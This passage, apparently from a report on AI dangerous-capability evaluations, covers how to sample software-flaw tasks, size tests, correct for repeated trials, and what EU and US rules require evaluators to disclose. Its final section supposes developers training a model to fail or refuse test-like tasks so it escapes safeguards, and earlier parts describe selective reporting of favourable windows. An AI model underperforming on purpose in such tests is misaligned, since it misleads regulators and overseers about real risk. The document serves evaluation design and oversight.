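The evaluator names the target population first, because every later choice depends on it. On 20 February the evaluator publishes this plan:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target population | Flaws in open-source web applications that run on Linux |
| Sampling frame | The public CVE list, queried on 15 April |
| Window | CVEs published from 1 to 31 March |
| Filters | Web applications whose vulnerable version has public source code |
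| Sample | 120 flaws drawn at random, in the hope of rebuilding about 96 |
| Setting | One-day, one attempt of two hours per flaw |
| Grading | Automatic, with a manual check of a random sample of passes and failures |
| Losses | Experts give up on a flaw after 20 hours, log the reason and do not replace it |

The window opens after the plan is published, so nobody can know which flaws the window will contain. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) explains that publishing a plan in advance protects a study only if the data do not exist yet, and that a researcher can run an existing language model first and write the plan afterwards. The paper proposes committing to the first suitable model released after the plan. In its tests, on two questions known to have no effect to find, prompts and settings that produced a false result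 on one model failed to do so on the next release about 73% of the time. The paper studied tuned prompts rather than chosen tasks, but the same reasoning applies, because an evaluator cannot pick favourable flaws that nobody has published yet.

A company about to release a model may not have time to wait for a future window. The next best option is a standing rule, such as testing every model on the flaws published in the last full calendar month before its test. The evaluator then cannot choose the dates, but outsiders have to trust that nobody tried out the tasks before the official run.

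Without the rule on losses, an evaluator could relabel awkward failures as technical problems. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, froze its tasks, budgets and exclusion rules before the first run, and its software would not start if certain files had changed since. The researchers decided whether a run was valid before they counted its outcome. They could replace a run that the model's provider rejected, up to a fixed limit, but a run in which the agent used up its allowance of actions counted as a failure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a question on whether the developers published in advance their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

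If a lost flaw is replaced with another random one, the sample returns to its original size but is still unbalanced. The replacement enters the test only if the experts can rebuild it, so the final set still consists of flaws that are easy to rebuild.

### Twelve windows and one headline

Suppose the evaluator had skipped the plan, tested the model on 40 flaws from each of the past 12 months and then chosen one month to report. The model's true success rate is 30% in every month. Chance alone spreads the monthly results around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 7.2 points. The highest of 12 independent results lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best month shows about

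30% + 1.63 × 7.2 ≈ 42%.

An evaluator who prefers a reassuring number can instead report the lowest month, about 19%. If the regulator treats 40% as dangerous, a single month chosen in advance would reach that level by chance about one time in nine, while the highest of 12 months would reach it about three times in four.

Readers cannot tell from the published result, including its confidence interval, that the month was one of 12. For 17 successes in 40, the interval runs from 29% to 58%, which is correct for a month chosen in advance.

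The size of the inflation depends on how independent the tries are. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) analyses the same problem for companies that privately test many versions of a model and publish the best score. It cites Meta's testing of 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so 27 of them inflate the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar they are. Overlapping windows reduce the inflation in the same way. If all 12 tests shared 20 of their 40 flaws, the best score would average about 38% instead of 42%.

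Even so, the effect can be large. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 private versions raised the best score by about 50 points on the scale of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

An evaluator who has already looked at 12 months can still correct the problem by reporting all of them. Together they contain 480 flaws, enough to estimate the rate to within about four percentage points, which is far more precise than an estimate from any one month.

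### Drawing by lot

In the invented test, 400 flaws from March pass the filters, which is too many to rebuild by hand. The evaluator shuffles the list using a random-number generator with a set starting number, called a seed, and takes the first 120 flaws. Anyone who uses the same list, program and seed gets the same 120.

If the list already exists, the evaluator can cherry-pick the seed too, by trying hundreds and keeping one that draws easy flaws. Publishing the seed in February, before the list exists, prevents this. A rule that takes the seed from a public event after the list is final, such as a lottery draw, also prevents it.

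A study of legal reasoning shows how much a random sample of tasks can differ from a hand-picked one. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared three language models with a system made by their company, Aethis, that combines a language model with a fixed engine for applying rules. The tasks came from LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal tasks. The researchers had chosen three for their fit with the system. To see whether that choice explained the results, they drew six more at random from 153 candidates, committing to the random seeds before reading the task descriptions.

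| Rival model | Aethis's lead on three curated tasks (99 cases) | Aethis's lead on six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1 points | 35.1 points |

The largest lead on any curated task was 41 points, over Sonnet 4.6. Simpson and colleagues describe the leads over the two Claude models on the random tasks as 1 to 3 points. Their results on individual random tasks range more widely, from a deficit of 1.8 points to a lead of 7.1, but the leads are clearly smaller than on the curated tasks.

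The GPT-5.4 result went the other way, and task selection is a poor explanation for it. With the standard LegalBench prompt and its worked examples, GPT-5.4 answered yes to almost every question on one of the random tasks. When Simpson and colleagues removed the examples, GPT-5.4's accuracy on that task rose from 54% to 93%, and Aethis's lead shrank from 43.5 points to 4.5. They reran only this task, so we don't know how much of the 35-point lead comes from the prompt.

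The 850 cases also come from only six tasks, so for conclusions about the rest of LegalBench, the sample size is six. If each task gets equal weight, the average lead over Sonnet 4.6 is 0.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from a deficit of 1.3 to a lead of 2.6. Even this small sample makes a large average lead over Sonnet unlikely, a conclusion the three curated tasks could not have supported.

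### How many flaws to test

The formula for a confidence interval, solved for the number of tasks, gives the sample size for a chosen margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a true rate of 50% and a margin of 10 points either way, the evaluator needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 tasks. A rate of 50% requires the most tasks, so an evaluator who has no idea of the rate can assume 50%.

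| Margin of error | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 35 | 81 | 96 |
| ± 5 points | 138 | 323 | 384 |
| ± 2 points | 864 | 2,017 | 2,401 |

A regulator with a threshold of 10% who wants to tell a model at 8% from one at 12% needs more than 800 tasks (bottom left corner of the table).

The formula works well enough for planning but is less suitable for reporting. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which performed well even on small tests.

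Comparing two models takes more tasks than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 30% and 40%, an evaluator needs about 350 tasks for each model if the models are tested on different tasks. If both are tested on the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 180 is enough, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired comparisons, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does a similar calculation.

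### Why 250 trials can be worth 60

Running each task several times produces more results but not the same number of independent ones. If the model has solved a task once, it'll probably solve it again. The standard correction divides the number of trials n by a design effect:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here m is the number of trials per task. The correlation r between two trials of the same task is 0 if the task makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if every trial of a task ends the same way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured r by running agents up to 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps, r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level.

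With the numbers from Anthropic's Firefox test, 50 starting points with five trials each and a success rate of 72.4%, the correction looks like this:

| Correlation r | Effective number of trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | ± 5.5 points |
| 0.30 | 114 | ± 8.2 points |
| 0.50 | 83 | ± 9.6 points |
| 0.77 | 61 | ± 11.2 points |
| 1 | 50 | ± 12.4 points |

Even the last row is too optimistic for the real Firefox test, where trials from different starting points ended up at the same two bugs. If every pair of the 250 trials had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials would be about two.

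In practice, an evaluator estimates the correction from the results, and doing so takes many tasks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. With fewer groups, the corrected margins still tend to be too narrow.

Mustahsan and colleagues also work out how to spend a fixed number of runs. For 400 runs, 100 tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 trials each. They assume an r of about 0.83, higher than any they measured on GAIA, but at 0.30 the reduction would still be 61%. (An earlier formula in the same paper divides by the total number of trials as if all were independent, which contradicts this result and should not be used.)

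Their advice to prefer more tasks assumes that a new task costs no more than another run. For software flaws, rebuilding is often the main expense. If rebuilding a flaw costs B and a run costs R, the most precise result for a given budget comes from about

√( (B / R) × (1 − r) / r )

trials per task. With $500 to rebuild a flaw, $5 per run and r = 0.5, that is ten trials. A budget of $30,000 then pays for 54 flaws and a margin of about 10 points at a 50% rate, compared with 59 flaws and 13 points if each gets a single run. With an automated system like CVE-Genie, which reproduces a flaw for a few dollars, one trial per task is about right.

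Flaws in the same product also resemble each other, but that alone does not call for a correction. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for one depends on how the sample was drawn. If the evaluator draws individual flaws at random from the March list, the ordinary interval is valid for March even if a quarter of the list is WordPress plugins. It may not be valid if the rate is applied to April, because a batch of flaws in some other product could appear that month.

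### From the log to the report

By the end of May, the hypothetical evaluator's experts have rebuilt 96 of the 120 flaws, and the model has exploited 36 of them. The log lists the other 24 and why each was lost. The success rate is 37.5%, with a Wilson interval of 28% to 47%. The rate for all 120 flaws would be 30% if the model had failed on every lost flaw and 50% if it had exploited them all. Allowing for chance variation widens that range to between 23% and 59%. A regulator with a threshold of 20% can act on this result because the whole range is above it, but one with a threshold of 40% needs more flaws, fewer losses or both.

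Evaluators also have to state whether the interval describes benchmark accuracy (on the tested flaws alone) or generalized accuracy (on all similar flaws). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST guidance known as AI 800-3, draws this distinction. The two intervals can differ widely. Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on 40 tasks with five trials each, and r is 0.5. The interval for benchmark accuracy is about 5 points either side, because it reflects only the randomness of the runs. The interval for generalized accuracy is 12 points either side, because another 40 tasks could have been harder or easier.

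Generalized accuracy refers to "similar" items, which nobody can list for a curated set. With a random draw from the March list, the similar items are the other flaws on that list. If evaluators tested every flaw on the list, the two accuracies would be the same for March, and the wider interval would matter only for claims about other months.

Keller and colleagues also tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST illustrates this with two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables, the models were fairly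 consistent from one try to the next but did better on some questions than others. On questions about logical fallacies, their results varied less between questions and more between tries at the same question. Running more trials per question would therefore help more on the fallacy set, while adding questions would help more on the table set.

### How long a window?

A short window contains few flaws, and a long one mixes periods that may differ. Suppose each month supplies 40 usable flaws, the model's true success rate is 30% this month, and it was two points higher for every month one goes back, because the software in the database keeps changing. An evaluator who wants the current rate faces this trade-off:

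| Window ending now | Error from chance | Error from old data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 points | 0 | 7.2 points |
| 3 months | 4.2 points | 2 points | 4.6 points |
| 6 months | 3.0 points | 5 points | 5.8 points |
| 12 months | 2.1 points | 11 points | 11.2 points |

(The total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.) A three-month window is best here. If the rate changed by only half a point a month, the best window would be about eight months. The evaluator rarely knows the speed of change in advance but can check for change by comparing the first and second halves of the window.

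Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. A random draw of 96 from those ten months would include about 18 flaws from October and five from January, so its success rate would reflect October much more than January.

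The kind of flaw changed along with the number. The share of flaws rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Where the age was known, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often. Six of the organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two-thirds of the increase. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the unexpected growth up to April to two organisations. A model's success rate could therefore rise or fall between two windows because one large issuer cleared a backlog.

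The growth also makes short windows more practical. CVE-Genie produced usable tasks for about 1% of the records in its window. At that rate, January 2026 would supply about 46 tasks and October about 180, so one week of October would supply nearly as many as all of January. But an evaluator can't plan on a particular number of CVEs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 for all of 2026, and the actual count had passed that by October. Testing every flaw in the window could therefore cost several times the budget, while drawing a sample of 120 costs about the same however long the list is.

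In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add severity scores and product details to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, which affects any frame that depends on those scores. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software used by the federal government and flaws in software officially classed as critical. Other entries stay in the database without these additions. An evaluator who filters on NIST's scores would now get a sample tilted towards government software and flaws already under attack. The evaluator could use the issuer's own score where one exists, though different issuers may score similar flaws differently. The invented plan avoids the problem by not filtering on severity.

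### Attacks that have not happened yet

A regulator may care most about the flaws that real attackers use, and ask for a sample of those. But attacks often become known long after a flaw is published. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A sample drawn from flaws published in a window that closed last month would therefore miss most of those that attackers will eventually use, and would include only the ones they took up fastest.

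The 80-day median may itself be too short. It covers only flaws that attackers had already exploited, so it leaves out recent flaws that they will exploit later. When the number of new flaws rises quickly, recent flaws also make up more of the list, which shortens the median even if attackers work no faster.

The same delay affects Garrity's count of flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited than others, since the figure for all flaws was about 1.4%. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. The 1.3% is the share exploited so far in one group of flaws, many of them probably only a few months old. If only half of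 the eventual attacks on that group were known when Garrity counted, the final figure would be about 2.6%. The count is good evidence that attackers had not used AI-found flaws on a large scale by mid-2026, but weak evidence about how many they will eventually use.

Lbath and colleagues get a much shorter delay, with a median of two to five days in every year since 2022. They used the US government's list of exploited flaws and counted only flaws that reached it within 90 days of publication. The two lists also cover different flaws. On its own decoy servers, VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it listed, and only 12 of those 61 were on the government's list.

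A fixed follow-up period like the 90 days makes windows comparable, because attackers have had the same amount of time to exploit each flaw. An evaluator who uses a 90-day period has to close the window at least 90 days before drawing the sample, and would still miss a large share of the slower attacks. Waiting longer would catch more of them, but by then newer models may have trained on public write-ups of the flaws. For most estimates of what a model *can* exploit, it is better to sample from all published flaws and analyze real attacks separately.

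### Full windows, random draws and mixtures

The evaluator could also test all 400 flaws from March, or combine a full window with a random draw. Suppose an automated tool tries to rebuild each flaw for $3 and succeeds with half of them. Experts can rebuild any of the others for $500 each, and each test run costs $5. The model solves 50% of the flaws that the tool can rebuild and 30% of the rest, so its true rate for March is 40%.

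| Design | Flaws tested | Cost | 95% margin for March | What an outsider needs to check the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw in the window | 400 | $103,000 | ± 3 points | Dates, filters and query date |
| Random draw of 120 | 120 | $31,000 | ± 8 points | The same, plus the seed |
| Tool on all 400, experts on a random 50 of its failures | 250 | $27,000 | ± 6 points | The same, plus the seed and the tool's log |

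(The margins assume one run per flaw and r = 0.5.)

The full window is the easiest to check and the most precise, but most of the money goes on rebuilding difficult flaws one by one. The mixed design is cheaper and more precise than the plain random draw. It uses every flaw that the tool can rebuild, and the 50 expert-built flaws represent the 200 that the tool could not. Without them, the evaluator would report 50% instead of 40%. The mixed design's advantage depends on how many flaws the tool can rebuild. If it rebuilt none, the whole estimate would be based on 50 flaws, with a margin of error of 13 points. The evaluator can also draw severe flaws more often than others and weight the results to correct for it.

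All three designs cover only March. If the regulator wants a rate for the whole year, the evaluator should draw tasks from every month. Suppose the monthly rates vary around the year's average with a standard deviation of five points. Testing ten random flaws from each of the 12 months then estimates the average to within about 9 points, while testing all 400 flaws from a single month estimates it only to within 10 and takes more than three times as many tests. But the year-long sample takes a year to collect, and by then the model may have a successor. An evaluator with a deadline can instead draw ten flaws from each of the previous 12 months, provided that the whole period falls after the model's training cutoff.

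## What laws and reporting standards ask about task selection

Sampling plans, random draws and logs of lost tasks help a regulator only if evaluators provide them, and AI laws and reporting standards so far give evaluators little reason to do so. Medicine is further ahead because researchers have measured how much the choice of patients distorts studies of diagnostic tests and have written checklists to deal with it.

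### How much the choice of patients matters

A study of a diagnostic test, such as a scan or a blood test, measures how well the test separates people who have a disease from people who do not. One way to find patients is to enrol everyone who comes to a hospital with suspicious symptoms between two dates. Doctors call these consecutive patients, and they form a date-bounded sample. A quicker way is to recruit one group with a confirmed diagnosis and another of healthy volunteers, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". These two groups leave out the people whom doctors find hardest to diagnose, such as those with early disease or another illness that looks similar.

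Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A test that is right for 80% of each group has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

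In 2006, one member of the original team took part in a larger analysis of 487 studies from a new set of reviews. The table gives the factor by which each feature raised or lowered the ratio, compared with studies without that feature.

| Feature of the study | 1999 analysis (95% interval) | 2006 analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sick and healthy groups | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) |
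| Patients not consecutive | No effect on average | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Data collected after the event | Not given | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | Not given | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) |
| No description of the patients | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) | Not given |

A factor of three would make a test that is right for 80% of each group appear right for 87%. The 2006 figure of 4.9 is higher but very uncertain, because only five of the 487 studies compared severe cases with healthy people.

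Selection can also make a test look worse. When researchers enrolled only people referred by a doctor for the test, the ratio fell by half. The 2006 team suspected that obviously ill patients had skipped the test and obviously well ones had never needed it, which left the doubtful cases. Benchmark builders create a similar bias when they discard every task that current models can solve.

The harm seems to come much more from recruiting the two groups separately than from testing only some of the patients. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008, *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*) started with 1,295 consecutive patients who might have had a blood clot in a deep vein. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of patients with and without a clot from this full list. For one blood test, 30% of positive results were correct in the full group, and the median across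 the samples was also 30%. The samples gave less precise but unbiased estimates, as expected when drawing at random from a complete list.

The bias does not always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, four of which used people with no suspected disease as controls. Removing those four did not materially change the results, although the remaining five were too few to rule out a moderate bias.

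### What medical researchers now have to report

STARD is a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Researchers who follow it state whether their patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and where and between what dates they recruited them. They also include a flow diagram showing how many patients dropped out at each stage.

QUADAS-2 is a tool for reviewing studies of diagnostic tests. The reviewer judges whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients, whether they avoided recruiting sick and healthy people as separate groups, and whether they excluded patients without good reason. In a later part, the reviewer also checks whether the analysis includes everyone who enrolled.

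These checklists have made weak sampling easier to see, but it still occurs. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* applied QUADAS-2 to 75 studies. All 57 that compared separate groups had a high risk of bias in how they chose patients, and none of the 75 had a low risk in every part of the checklist.

A sample described as "consecutive" can also be filtered. Every study reviewed in *The effectiveness of ultrasound in the detection of fractures in adults* enrolled patients consecutively, but only four recruited everyone who was eligible. Half the studies took patients only when a researcher or ultrasound operator was on duty. A test set described as "every flaw published in May that we could rebuild" is filtered in a similar way, and the restriction to flaws the testers could rebuild may matter more than the dates.

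Medical studies also have attrition. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test* reviewed studies of a test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections. All but three left out patients whose diagnosis was unclear or whose test score fell in the middle range, which probably made the test look more accurate. In the 2006 analysis, fewer than half of the 487 studies reported their dropouts, so the team could not measure their effect.

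### Where the comparison with AI fails

In this comparison, the AI model corresponds to the diagnostic test and the tasks correspond to the patients. But the medical factors combine errors among sick and healthy people, while most hacking tests contain only the equivalent of sick people, software with a known flaw. If the bias affects both groups equally, a factor of three corresponds to √3, or about 1.7, in each. In the formula for selection bias, an r of √3 turns a true success rate of 30% into 43%. GPT-4 scored 87% on fifteen chosen vulnerabilities, while the best agent on CVE-Bench scored 25%, both with a description of the flaw. Selection alone would need an r of about 20 to produce that gap, which is another reason to doubt that it did.

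Hospital doctors need to know a test's accuracy among consecutive patients because they have to treat whoever comes in. The average over a date window is less useful to someone worried about attackers than to a hospital, because attackers choose their targets.

AI tests can also change the models they measure, because a developer can train a model on the kind of task it expects. A blood test does not get better when its maker learns which clinic will run the study. The mix of published software flaws also changed noticeably within 2026, while next year's patients with suspected blood clots will probably resemble this year's.

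### The EU code of practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, is the most detailed official text on AI evaluations. Companies that sign it can use it to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. It contains no rule on how to choose test tasks, though several provisions come close to one.

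An appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, including its diversity and how it differs from the real world. The examples for internal validity include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and keeping test data out of training. A careful evaluator could read a duty to sample well into these definitions, but a large, diverse, well-documented set of hand-picked tasks could still satisfy the examples.

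Before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the tests and tasks and gives all results relevant to the risks. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. This is the code's only use of random sampling, and it applies to the results of tests the company has already chosen. If a grading error affected one attempt in ten, five random samples would include an affected attempt only 41% of the time.

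The public gets less information than the regulator. Companies have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary only has to include "high-level descriptions" of the results.

Task selection could matter most in the code's exemption from independent outside evaluation. A company normally has to bring in outside evaluators, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Cybench would not distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from Claude Mythos Preview, because both scored 100%, although Mythos Preview did far better on every harder test. The code also requires that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the company have no other reason to expect greater risk. Those conditions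 should exclude such an extreme case, but the company that benefits from the exemption still chooses the benchmarks.

### STREAM and the guidance from NIST

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, comes closest to a rule on task selection. It has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero. Under the criterion on the number of questions, evaluators who ran only part of a test earn the full point only if they give the size of the whole test and explain how they chose the part they ran, for example at random.

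OpenAI said it ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the rest. That explanation would probably meet this criterion if STREAM covered cybersecurity, though it doesn't address the larger question of how the benchmark's builders chose the 40 tasks. An evaluator who ran part of a test without explaining the choice would lose only half a point.

To earn the full point on another criterion, evaluators have to report whether an example question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose whether they set their thresholds before or after running the test. They stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a report on badly chosen tasks can still earn a perfect score.

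| What evaluators disclose | Medical checklists | STREAM | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they chose the cases | Consecutive, random or convenience | Only if they ran part of a longer test | No specific rule |
| Start and end dates | Yes | No | No |
| Cases lost before the analysis | Yes, with a flow diagram | Only through the size of the full test | No specific rule |
| Typical examples | No | Yes, for full credit | Five random samples, to the regulator |

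In the US, NIST published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, lists three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement does not mention how to sample tasks. Evaluators who choose a benchmark accept its builders' choice of tasks, so advice on benchmarks makes risk estimates more accurate only if evaluators also examine how the builders chose those tasks.

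NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves task selection out of its best-practice document, which does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or how to interpret the results. The document also excludes tests of AI agents, which include most of the hacking tests discussed so far, and refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft.

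### The three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe particular tests or a way of choosing tasks. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that described a hand-picked set as random, but probably not one that reported results from a hand-picked set without saying how it chose the tasks.

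New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments, required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their tests. Even that version did not address task selection, because an outsider can repeat a badly chosen test and get the same misleading rate.

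Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The main duties in all three laws concern frameworks and incident reports, along with audits in Illinois, rather than how companies pick test tasks.

An audit reveals more about task selection when the company has committed to a specific way of choosing tasks. If a company promises in its framework to test every model on all software flaws published in the previous calendar month, an auditor can rebuild that list and check whether any are missing. If it promises only "rigorous cybersecurity evaluations", the auditor has nothing to compare the tasks with. Companies write their own frameworks, so they have some reason to prefer the vaguer promise.

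### What readers of company reports cannot check

McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies with this freedom often omitted basic details of method from their reports on new models and presented private tests with little documentation. Some companies also changed published benchmarks without explaining the changes clearly. For its report on o3, for example, OpenAI used a test of laboratory protocols that it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change probably made the test more realistic, but scores on the two versions are not comparable.

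*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and two co-authors, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One weakness in all three was a lack of examples of the test material. Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably less informative.

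For a private test, the most important missing figure is often the number of tasks the company wrote and then dropped. Suppose a company reports that its model correctly answered 20 of 50 private questions, or 40%. If the company had written 80 questions and discarded 30, the rate on all 80 could be anywhere from 25% to 62.5%. The company may have had good reasons for discarding them, such as ambiguous wording or errors in the answer key. But a reader who doesn't know about the 30 questions can't calculate this range or ask whether anyone removed them after seeing the model's answers.

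### Requiring disclosure

The easiest remedy is to require evaluators to publish the sampling frame, the dates, the filters and the number of tasks lost at each step. Evaluators who keep ordinary records already have this information. CVE-Bench would have answered most of the open questions by also reporting how many vulnerabilities met the stated conditions and how many the team could not rebuild. For flaws in the public CVE list, the disclosure would also give attackers little new information.

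Disclosure alone does not improve the choice of tasks. A company could state truthfully that its staff had picked 40 tasks by judgement and lost none. The Lyme disease studies show that researchers can keep using a weak design long after reviewers have learned to spot it. People can also fill in a long form with stock phrases that satisfy the rule but inform nobody, which is why McCaslin and colleagues tried to write narrow, concrete questions.

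Still, a regulator can give more weight to tests with a complete record and treat missing information as a warning. The medical evidence offers some support for this, since Lijmer and colleagues found that studies that did not describe their patients reported inflated accuracy. Disclosure takes little effort, so it is worth requiring for every test that a company cites in a decision about risk.

### Letting the regulator or auditor set the dates

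A regulator could go further and choose the date window. This would prevent the evaluator from trying several months and publishing only the results from the most convenient one. If every company used the same window, their results would also be easier to compare. This would add little work, because somebody has to choose the dates anyway.

A fixed rule, such as using flaws from the last full month before the test, leaves a loophole because the company chooses when to submit its model. It could test the model itself on each month's public flaws and submit it after a month with a low success rate. With 40 flaws a month and a true success rate of 30%, the lowest of three monthly rates averages about 24%. Few companies would delay a major release by months for that difference, unless a threshold lay between 24% and 30%. The regulator can close the loophole by naming the month only after the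 company has submitted a final version.

A common window can be unfair in other ways. It may fall after one model's training cutoff and before another's, so that only the second model could have been trained on information about the flaws. A large batch of fixes from one vendor could distort every company's results. Spreading the sample over several months reduces the effect of such a batch but makes the training-cutoff problem more likely. The evaluator would still control the filters and decide when to give up on a flaw, so the regulator would also need the evaluator to disclose these choices.

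### Third-party draws from a frozen model's point of view

Under the strictest option, the developer first freezes the model, fixing the exact version to be tested. A third party then draws the tasks and runs or supervises the test. The developer can't adjust the model to the particular tasks, and the evaluator can't drop tasks after seeing the results.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tests models before release and has published its findings separately from the developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that process both images and text.

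Delay is the main practical objection. Each flaw in CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours to rebuild by hand. At that rate, 96 flaws would take about 480 to 2,300 hours, or roughly 2.5 to 11.5 weeks for a team of five. Under the EU code, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, and a company with a finished model will be reluctant to wait longer.

The third party can avoid most of the delay by rebuilding each month's flaws in advance and drawing from this pool once a model is frozen. At the prices in the earlier worked example, rebuilding and testing a full month of 400 flaws costs about $103,000, or $1.2 million for a year. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Split among that many companies, the pool would cost each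 one roughly $80,000 to $250,000 a year. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even $250,000 would be at most 0.05% of such a company's revenue. Rebuilding flaws in hard targets, such as web browsers with their defences on, would cost much more.

A mistake in building a shared pool would affect every company's results, whereas separate evaluators might make different mistakes. The third party also needs enough access to get the model's best performance, but outside evaluators often receive limited access and little time. An unbiased sample is of little use if a weak agent or a short time limit holds the model back. If the company keeps changing the model after the freeze, the result gradually stops applying to the version people use. Third-party draws therefore make most sense for the few tests that decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

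### Developers who train for the test

Developers can learn what kind of task to expect if the sampling frame is published or stays the same every month. They have a reason to train for higher scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may let them avoid extra safeguards, so some might train a model to fail or refuse tasks that look like the test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning.

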